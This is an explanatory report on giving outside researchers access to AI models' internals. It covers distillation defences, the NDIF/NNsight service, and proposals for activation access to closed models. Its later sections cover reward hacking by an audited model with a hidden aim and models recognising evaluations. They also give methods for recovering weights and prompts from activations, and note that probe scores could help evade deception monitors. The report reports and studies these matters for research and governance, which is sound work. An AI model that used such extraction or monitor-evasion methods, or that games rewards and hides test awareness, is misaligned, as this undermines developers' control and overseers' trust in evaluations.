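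Most tests of these methods assume that the copier trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues let students give more weight to the answers that helped them most. Against leading defences, this raised the students' accuracy by roughly 50% compared with the usual test. The figure is a lower bound, because a real copier could also send new requests. Their own defence slowed generation less, taking about 1.6 times the normal time on one set of problems instead of 2.9 times, but they conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

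Returning log-probabilities from the unaltered model would probably weaken this defence, because a copier could see which tokens the developer had forced and discard them. The developer could return the altered model's log-probabilities instead, but these would mislead honest customers.

### The US response in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February, though Google's example involved only 100,000 queries to Gemini. On 23 April, a White House memo accused groups based mainly in China of industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national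 security, doubted that these plans would worry the Chinese developers.

The September advisory from the three agencies recommends that companies detect suspicious activity, share intelligence and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. These recommendations don't include withholding log-probabilities. The agencies also warn that distillers check response quality to detect such countermeasures.

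If a developer altered its responses to suspected distillers and mistook a researcher for one, the researcher would unknowingly evaluate a worse model than the one other customers use. An auditor comparing samples of text over time might also report that the model had changed when only the responses to the auditor's account had.

### How much protection withholding them buys

No published experiment in this literature compares copies of a current closed model made with and without log-probabilities. The closest measurement is Anshumann and colleagues' improvement of 0.06 in loss. Without a teacher, their 300-million-parameter student's loss fell from 2.81 to 2.48 when the training text grew from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. If each doubling of the text lowered the loss by the same amount, an improvement of 0.06 was roughly equivalent to training on 1.5 times as much text. At 100 billion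 tokens, the students with and without a teacher had the same loss, though the teacher still raised test scores by about one point.

If the same factor applied to Claude, which is a large assumption, withholding log-probabilities would have forced Alibaba to collect 50% more exchanges. That is 14.4 million on top of the 28.8 million in the June letter, or about five days of collection at the peak rate Anthropic later reported. Log-probabilities could be worth more to a copier with little data, or less because those for a final answer leave out the hidden reasoning. In either case, the added expense looks like one a large company could afford.

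Developers have separate reasons to restrict log-probabilities combined with a logit bias, which can expose exact parameters, and activations, which would give a student model still more to match. Against distillation alone, a quota on log-probabilities would probably protect a model about as well as a complete ban. Checking whether a served model has changed takes ten one-token requests, and the full surrogate comparison on BoolQ took 30,786 requests per model. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February post involved more than 150,000 exchanges, most of them presumably much longer than one token. A quota between those levels would be enough for most audits but of little use to a copier. The developer would have to apply it to verified people or institutions rather than to accounts, because a network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts would otherwise get 20,000 quotas.

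## NDIF: a public service for reading and changing activations

Commercial APIs don't return activations, but the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does for open-weight models. This public research service, run by a team at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large models loaded on shared machines and lets researchers read or change almost any number the models compute. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the programming library researchers use to access it.

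NDIF's developers built it because most research on the internals of models studied weak ones. They surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. The typical open-weight model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the typical model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Hardware is part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to hold its weights.

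### How an experiment reaches the model

The researcher writes a short Python script on an ordinary computer. NNsight loads the names and shapes of the model's layers but not the weights. Inside a marked block, the script lists what to read, what to calculate from it and what to write back. NNsight records these operations in what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, instead of running them immediately.

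The graph connects to the model through getters, which take values out of the model's computation, and setters, which put values back in. To steer a model at layer 16, for example, a getter takes the activation $h$, the graph adds $\alpha v$ to it, and a setter returns the result to the same place. A setter can't write to a point that its own getter depends on, because each value would then have to be computed before the other.

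NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to the server, which runs the recorded operations during the model's forward pass, the computation that turns the prompt into logits. When the model reaches layer 16, the server applies the change, and the later layers continue from the new value. The server then returns only the values that the script marked with a save command.

Returning only those values greatly reduces the amount of data sent. The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model, for 3 billion tokens. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*. A researcher who only wants a probe's score can have the server calculate it and return one number per token.

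Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, instead sends activations to the researcher's machine, which changes them and sends them back. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

### Swapping one activation

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the code for a typical experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. The experiment tests whether one activation carries the information that determines which city the model names.

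1. Run the prompt "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Save the activation that leaves the sixth layer at the last token of "Colosseum".
2. Run "The Louvre is located in the city of" as far as the same layer. Without any change, the model would go on to predict "Paris".
3. Replace the activation at the last token of "Louvre" with the saved one, and let the other 26 layers run.
4. Read the logits for the next token. The model now predicts "Rome".

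The size of the effect is the change in the gap between the two cities' logits. If $z$ is a logit in the normal run and $z'$ the same logit after the swap, the effect is

$$\Delta = (z'_{\text{Rome}} - z'_{\text{Paris}}) - (z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}}).$$

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that "Paris" has a logit of 18 and "Rome" 13 before the swap, and that they have 15 and 16 afterwards. The "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit rises from -5 to +1, so the effect is 6.

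The second prompt still contains the word "Louvre", and the swap changed only 4,096 numbers at one position, so that activation must carry information about the landmark that later layers use to determine the city. Other activations may carry it too. To check, a researcher would repeat the swap at every layer and token, which takes 320 runs for a prompt of ten tokens.

The saved activation doesn't have to leave the server. The published code runs both prompts in one batch and copies the activation from one to the other. NNsight can also group two runs into one request, with the second run using a value from the first.

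An ordinary chat API would need several additions to support this experiment:

| Step | What the API would need |
|---|---|
| Choose the token | Raw text as input, and a way to refer to a token by its position. Chat APIs wrap text in a message format |
| Save the activation | A way to name a layer and position, and either return the activation or keep it for the next run |
| Insert it | A way to replace an activation partway through the forward pass |
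| Read the effect | Log-probabilities for "Paris" and "Rome" |

Commercial APIs have offered only the last of these steps, for which a list of 20 log-probabilities would be enough if it included both cities. Claude and GPT-6 Astra don't support even that step.

### Sharing one loaded model

NDIF loads a large model once and runs every researcher's experiments on that copy, since a separate copy for each researcher would be too expensive. Researchers can share the copy because an intervention changes the activations in one run and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

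Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same library directly on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed loading the model and then swapping activations in a batch of 32 short sentences. The last column, calculated from their times, gives the number of batches after which the researcher's own machine would have been faster overall.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | One batch, own machine | One batch, NDIF | Batches to break even |
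|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s | 1 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 9 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 114 |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each batch takes longer because the request travels over a network. Someone who has four H100s and plans thousands of runs would therefore finish sooner without NDIF. The service mainly helps researchers who don't have such a machine, and for them an extra 0.4 seconds per batch on a 70-billion-parameter model hardly matters.

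The shared copy is also a bottleneck. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B, each requesting the output of one random layer, the median waiting time grew roughly in line with the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. The tested version handled requests one after another. Combining several users' experiments in a single forward pass was planned for later.

Commercial providers ordinarily process different customers' requests together in batches, so they would also want to know how much an experiment slows down the other customers in its batch, which these tests don't measure. NNsight now works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models at high speed, so a provider might not need entirely separate software for researchers.

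### Limits on submitted code

Letting strangers run code on the server that hosts a model is a security risk. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool from 2021 that lets the company's researchers inspect large models remotely. Garçon accepts arbitrary code, which makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. An intervention graph is easier to control because it lists known operations, which a server could check before running any of them.

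NNsight has since moved away from that design. In version 0.6.2, described in NDIF's *nnsight*, the library captures the researcher's Python code itself. The code runs alongside the model and waits whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. Researchers also write ordinary Python for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, according to NDIF's page for that version. This is more convenient because a script can contain normal loops and conditions, but it brings NDIF closer to running the kind of arbitrary code that made Garçon unsafe to share.

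NDIF also publishes its server software, with instructions that warn about the risks of running it. A server without user accounts, the default for a private copy, treats requests as trusted unless they are marked otherwise. Trusted code runs in the same process as the model and its weights. An operator can have the server run untrusted code in a fresh process for each request, but the instructions call this "process separation, not a security boundary". They tell operators to set up authentication before anyone else can reach the server.

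These are defaults for private copies, and the public service may have stricter settings. With open-weight models, malicious code could disrupt the service or interfere with other people's experiments, but there is no reason to steal the weights, which are already public. A closed developer would have far more to lose, so it would probably prefer something like the original graph, with a short list of permitted operations.

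NDIF lets a model's developer decide who may use the model. Before sending a request, NNsight has to download the model's outline from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. If the developer restricts downloads there, only people it has approved can use the model through NDIF.

### Models, users and funding in 2026

NDIF is free. Anyone in the world can use the NNsight software on their own hardware, but the publicly funded machines are for researchers and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Users sign up for a key, as with a commercial API. Since October 2025 they have also been able to run experiments without writing code, on a website called Workbench.

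NDIF's hardware is modest by commercial standards. *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and four older A40s in each of six others. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 of the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory on the H200 machine. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the two can't be loaded there at the same time.

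NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints saved during training. The four models on the main list date from 2024 and January 2025. NDIF has made bigger models easier to study, but the ones it features are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026.

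NDIF's funding comes mostly from the US government. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of public spending, lists the grant as running from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025, the NSF had committed $6.19 million of the grant. The University of Illinois provides the computing capacity. The project also trains researchers through a network of 63 universities and colleges.

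NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that use the service or the NNsight library. This is good evidence that researchers want the tools, but weaker evidence of demand for remote access. NNsight can also run small models on a laptop, and the total doesn't separate that work from research that required NDIF's machines.

### Ember, Neuronpedia and Tinker

Companies and nonprofit groups have offered narrower interfaces to open-weight models. Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024, with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers worked with "features" instead of raw activations. To find them, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

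$$h \approx \sum_i f_i v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is meant to stand for a recognizable concept, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given token. A customer could search for a feature, see where it was active and turn it up or down, which steered the model with a vector from Goodfire's dictionary.

In one of Goodfire's examples, a program checked for a pattern typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and strengthened a refusal feature when it detected the pattern. Another program classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using only three features, one of which represented partial ownership stakes.

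An interface made of features gives the provider more control than one that returns raw activations. Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and also filtered prompts and replies. Harmful features are among those safety researchers most want to study, so Goodfire invited these researchers, in *Our Approach to Safety*, to apply for access to the removed features. Researchers who use features also miss anything about the model that the autoencoder fails to capture.

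Ember's public API has probably closed. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a page about an earlier demonstration, that its autoencoder interface and API "have been deprecated". *Goodfire*, an entry in API Evangelist's directory of APIs, reports that the company is moving its interpretability work to a newer platform, Silico. If the notice covers Ember, the API lasted about 14 months. Anyone who built a study on it can still download the Llama models but would have to rebuild the experiment with other tools.

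Neuronpedia is an open-source platform funded partly by donations, and it is still running. It started with a game in which people wrote explanations of what features represent. The game collected more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Neuronpedia turned to serving researchers and, by its own account, hosted the first interpretability and steering API. Goodfire later made a similar claim for Ember.

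Much of Neuronpedia consists of stored data that programs can look up. For example, a program can request feature 4232 of a particular autoencoder at layer 3 of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and get back its explanation and stored examples of text that activates it. The site also offers live steering and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, released the software that runs these tools, so other groups can host them too.

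Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives access to training instead of activations. It launched in October 2025 with open-weight models as large as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program calls the company's servers to compute gradients, update the weights, generate text and save the result.

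Customers can also define their own loss, but it can depend only on log-probabilities, as Thinking Machines explains in its technical reference. If $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ and $\theta$ is any one of the weights being trained, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}.$$

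The customer's loss determines the first factor, and the second depends on the model, so the customer can choose what the model learns without seeing its activations. A safety researcher could fine-tune a model to see whether a dangerous ability emerges, but couldn't train a probe or penalize a model whenever a probe detected deception. Tinker therefore offers part of what Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access without showing the customer the model's internals.

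| Service | Reading internals | Changing activations | Training | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Any activation or gradient | Yes | Small add-ons and probes | Running, free |
| Ember | Features | By steering features | Not advertised | API deprecated |
| Neuronpedia | Features and activations | By steering | Not advertised | Running, open source |
| Tinker | Log-probabilities only | No | Yes, with a custom loss | Running, commercial |

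### Why public weights leave leakage untested

NDIF shows that many researchers can share a large model, change its activations remotely and get back only what they ask for, at a tolerable speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer the same access to closed models while keeping the weights secret, but they didn't test how much an interface like theirs would reveal.

The paper's safeguard for the weights is that users work with a copy of them, which stops one user from damaging the model for everyone else but doesn't stop anyone from reading the weights. Even if the server refused every direct request for a weight, a user could work out the output matrix by choosing the final activation and looking at the resulting logits. In the four-token model from earlier, replacing the final activation with (1, 0) gives the logits 1, 2, 0 and 2, which are the first column of the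 matrix. Replacing it with (0, 1) gives the second column, 2, 1, 1 and -1.

The same method would recover the whole output matrix of Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 chosen activations, one for each column. This is easy with NNsight, which lets a script apply any part of the model to any vector. The recovered matrix would be in its original coordinates, making it more complete than what Carlini and colleagues got from OpenAI's API. Earlier layers would also be exposed, because NNsight gives the direct access to feed-forward blocks that Hasan and Vassilev's attack requires.

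None of this matters on NDIF, because anyone can download Llama's weights from Meta. So nobody has had to find out which limits on reading and writing activations would stop such attacks, or how many useful experiments those limits would still allow.

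## Proposals for access to the activations of closed models

The main APIs for closed models offer nothing like NDIF, but researchers have proposed several ways to change this since 2022. These researchers all recognize that access to activations could help someone copy the model, but none of the main proposals measures how much it would help.

### From submitted tools to access levels

In the 2022 paper that proposed structured access, Shevlane asked how deeply outsiders could study a model before they learned enough to recreate it. Perhaps they could examine individual neurons, or only the activations of whole layers. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could write a tool to automate the analysis, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would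 help others reproduce the model.

Shevlane preferred controlled interaction to disclosure because recipients can pass on disclosed information and the developer can't take it back. This concern applies strongly to activations, because a developer that closes a researcher's account still can't recall the activations the researcher has already downloaded.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find the minimum access that each kind of safety research needs.

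| Research area | Papers | Used only an API | Access the research mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, sets of related models, details of training |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Many samples, preferably fine-tuning too |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing activations and weights |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. Of the 25 papers on it, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, nine studied open models and two combined several kinds of access. Outsiders did almost none of the interpretability work on closed models.

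Bucknall and Trager left activations out of the research API they recommended because they considered internal data too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature. Their API would offer logits, fine-tuning, stable model versions, sets of related models and more information about each model. The objection that the methods are immature is weaker now. Their interviewees said interpretability research worked mostly on toy models, but in 2026 Anthropic used interpretability to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

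Bucknall and Trager also point out that a researcher may not need to see activations to use them, for example to train a probe, or to switch off part of a model and observe the effect. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map where a model processes a fact without knowing the exact values. But another expected any service that allowed this to reveal much of the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the model's components.

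Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors access to more than a model's text outputs. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. With text alone, an auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only text can only compare the model's replies to conservative and liberal users, while one with access to activations can train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. They argue that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model treats the groups alike than a comparison of replies would give. But the classifier may fail because it is too simple or uses activations from the wrong layer. It will also usually succeed when users state their politics outright, and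 success doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It argues that black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

One argument for giving evaluators access to activations is that they need more than text when the text contains less of the model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, evaluators who read only text will see less and less of the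 reasoning behind an answer.

Charnock and colleagues turned the debate into three access levels for outside evaluators. Each includes the access in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, reasoning traces, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
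| AL2 | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, filter responses | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients and logits, custom training objectives, full access to filters | More than 20 business days | Still larger jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels also cover information about the model, from a list of excluded training topics at AL1 to a detailed breakdown of the training data at AL3.

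Charnock and colleagues class reading activations as grey-box access, but their grey-box level, AL2, doesn't include it. An evaluator who only wants to run a probe therefore has to ask for AL3, which also includes gradients and the ability to change the model's internal state. A read-only level between AL2 and AL3 would be easier for a developer to accept.

### What the EU asks for and what evaluators get

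The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commits the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, it doesn't explain what that means in practice. It is more specific on other points:

- Evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
- For monitoring after release, they should get the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their reasoning traces.
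- Where an evaluation calls for it, they should get the system prompt, training data and earlier test results.

Under the code, appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. On their reading, activations go beyond the state of the art, so the code permits developers to share them but doesn't clearly require it.

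Under this interpretation, best practice means what developers already accept, so no developer has to share activations as long as none of them does. If one large developer started sharing them, the others would find it harder to call that access experimental.

Evaluators have often received less time than the code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI assured METR, another evaluation group, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, unusually deep access to their safety filters, including several versions of the filters, their scores and their known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

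Lack of access to activations makes test results harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model may have recognized them as tests. A model's activations may still represent this recognition when its replies don't show it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that evaluators from several organizations will work inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If those teams can use tools that read activations, the outside evaluators should be able to use them too.

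### How activations expose weights

A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. If it stores each number in two bytes, one activation vector per layer takes up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. The table shows how much data an API would return for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Data returned | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 GB |
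| Activations from one layer | 16 MB |
| Text descriptions of 50 activations, 500 tokens each | 100 kB |
| One probe score per token | 2 kB |

The easiest weights to recover are those in the output matrix $W$. If the API returns final activations as well as logits, a copier can put them in two matrices, $H$ and $Z$, with one column for each token. Then $Z = WH$, and ordinary least squares gives

$$W = Z H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1},$$

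as long as $H$ contains at least as many independent columns as the hidden size. In the four-token model from earlier, the activations (1, 2) and (2, -1) gave "blue" logits of 5 and 0. If the matrix row for "blue" is $(a, b)$, then $a + 2b = 5$ and $2a - b = 0$, so the row must be (1, 2).

Carlini and colleagues could recover a model's output matrix only up to an unknown linear transform. Someone who also knew the activations could recover the matrix itself. For a hidden size of 8,192, nine prompts of 1,000 tokens would probably be enough. This follows from the algebra, although rounding would add small errors. With log-probabilities instead of logits, one vector added to every row of the matrix would remain unknown, but it would not affect the model's output probabilities.

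Returning only a short list of log-probabilities makes the attack much slower. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the matrix has 1.6 billion entries. A list of 20 log-probabilities gives 19 equations per position, because one token serves as the reference. The copier would need at least 86 million positions, and more in practice because rare tokens seldom appear in the list. A developer that wants to share final activations should avoid returning full logits with them.

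Activations from successive layers are more dangerous. They give a copier the input and output of every layer, so the copier can train a replacement for each layer separately. For layer $\ell$, the replacement $f$ has to minimize

$$\sum_t \big\| f(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}) - h_{\ell,t} \big\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the position in the text. The earlier positions appear because the attention part of a layer uses them. In ordinary distillation, a student has to work out what all its layers should do from the teacher's final output. Here each layer has its own target, and the copier can train all 80 at once.

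Comparing the number of weights with the number of output values gives a rough estimate of the minimum data needed. Each layer has about 875 million weights, and each token supplies 8,192 output values for that layer, so about 107,000 tokens would supply as many values as the layer has weights. That is only 107 prompts of 1,000 tokens, and their activations would take up 140 GB, the same as the model's weights.

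The real requirement must be higher, perhaps much higher, because the layers are nonlinear and the activations from similar texts overlap. A mixture-of-experts model would require still more tokens, because each token passes through only a few experts. But even 1,000 times the minimum would be 107 million tokens. The largest alleged distillation campaign against Claude involved more exchanges than that, and most exchanges presumably contained many tokens.

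There is little direct evidence of how well a model's weights could be reconstructed from its activations. Bucknall and Trager state that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without significant difficulty, but they give no measurement. Casper and colleagues warn that the products of weights and activations may allow the weights to be reconstructed, but say that a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. They conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model.

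In the closest experiment, Hasan and Vassilev copied a block of a small image classifier, but they could choose the block's inputs, which a read-only API wouldn't allow. Khilar's toy network suggests that recovering the exact weights may be impossible. That wouldn't stop someone from copying a layer, because the copy only has to behave like the original.

### How activations expose text

Activations can also reveal a model's input text. The vector that enters the first layer comes from a lookup table, so it identifies its token exactly. Anyone who can query the model can record the vector for each token in the vocabulary and match other vectors against that list.

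Activations from deeper layers mix in information from earlier tokens, but someone who can run the same model could still recover the text by searching one token at a time. This is possible because an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. After working out the first ten tokens, the searcher can try every candidate for the eleventh and keep the one that reproduces the activation. With 200,000 candidates per token, 1,000 tokens would take at most 200 million trials, and far fewer if the likely candidates are tried first. This inference assumes that different tokens almost always produce measurably different activations.

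Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities, which suggests that prompts could also be reconstructed from activations. The model computes those probabilities from the final activation, so for someone who knows the output matrix, the activation contains at least as much information about the prompt.

This risk is small for researchers who study their own prompts, because they already know the text, apart from any system prompt the developer has added. It becomes serious if they study real conversations, for example to find out how often a model deceives its users. The developer could run that analysis itself and release only totals.

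### Describing activations in words

A developer could also return a written description of an activation instead of the numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to do this at Anthropic. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close, which they measure as

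$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair first learned from summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in other ways. One test concerned the problem Apollo had raised. They took the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description showed that the model suspected a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those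 ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text.

The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away, which is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. The rate isn't a probability, though, and depends on which tokens the researchers sample. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

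The descriptions also helped AI agents in a complete audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of exploiting supposed errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify this aim without seeing any training data, while agents that used a sparse autoencoder instead couldn't do so reliably. The descriptions didn't help the agents find many more of the model's odd habits, but they helped connect those habits to a single cause.

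An outside researcher would need some control over which layer the descriptions cover, because descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden aim, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits and not what linked them.

A description sometimes only suggests where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Anthropic then found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. An outsider could have formed the same hypothesis but couldn't have confirmed it without the training data.

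The descriptions are often wrong in detail. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, and there is no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes.

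In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was building monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outsiders would have another reason to be cautious, because the developer trains the tools and could train them to leave things out.

Descriptions contain far less data than activations. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,800 bits, compared with 131,072 for one activation. But descriptions may contain exactly what a developer wants to hide, because they sometimes quote the prompt word for word and can reveal reasoning the model didn't write down. A company that withholds reasoning traces to prevent distillation would probably not want to publish descriptions of that reasoning either.

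### Four designs compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. No one has tested these designs against one another on a closed model.

| Design | Research value | Leakage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe scores | Low to moderate | Very low, but may help users evade monitors | Training and checking the probes |
| Text descriptions | Moderate | Moderate, including quoted text and unwritten reasoning | Up to 500 generated tokens per activation |
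| Submitted code with limited output | High | Low for weights, higher for short secrets | Isolation, code review and support |
| Vetted researchers in a secured environment | Highest | Depends mainly on the people | Vetting, supervision and few places |

**Fixed probe scores.** A developer could publish a few probes, such as for deception or awareness of testing, and return their scores with each token. This would take almost no extra compute, since a probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token while the model performs roughly 140 billion operations. The scores would let outsiders track known problems across prompts and model versions. They wouldn't help much with problems the developer hadn't thought of, as the results of Goyal and colleagues' lie probes suggest.

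The probes have to stay fixed because a user who could choose them could reconstruct the activations. In the four-token model, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the two entries of the activation. For a hidden size of 8,192, it takes 8,192 such probes on the same token. It is safer to let users supply only labelled examples, from which the developer trains a probe that users can't see. A user with enough of those probes' scores could still recover the activation up to an unknown transform, and a student model could learn from that. A developer could allow custom probes if it limited how many each institution could run on the same text.

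Fixed scores could also help someone planning misuse, because they could rewrite a prompt until the deception score fell. If the developer used the same probe to monitor customers, the rewritten prompt would get past it. The published probes should therefore differ from those used for monitoring.

**Text descriptions.** Unlike fixed scores, descriptions would let researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, but they are much more expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, 50 descriptions of 500 tokens each would cost $1.25, and describing every token of a 1,000-token prompt would cost $25. The details are often wrong, so researchers also need another way to test what they find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with steering, training data and other internal methods. Outsiders wouldn't have most of these, so if a service offered only descriptions, they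 would be left with many hypotheses they couldn't check.

In Shevlane's first arrangement, researchers submit code and receive limited output. This suits many of the experiments they want to do, such as training their own probes, steering the model or swapping activations between prompts. The full Colosseum experiment from the previous section takes 320 runs, but each run returns a single two-byte number, so the full result is 640 bytes.

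A limit on output caps how much data a user can steal, whatever code they run. If each job can return at most 2 kB, extracting 140 GB of weights would take 70 million jobs. The limit has to apply to all of an institution's jobs together. An output limit offers little protection for short secrets, such as the hidden size, which fits in two bytes, or a 1,000-token system prompt, which would fit in a few jobs. To protect those, the developer would also have to restrict what the code can do, for instance by accepting only approved operations, as NDIF's original design did.

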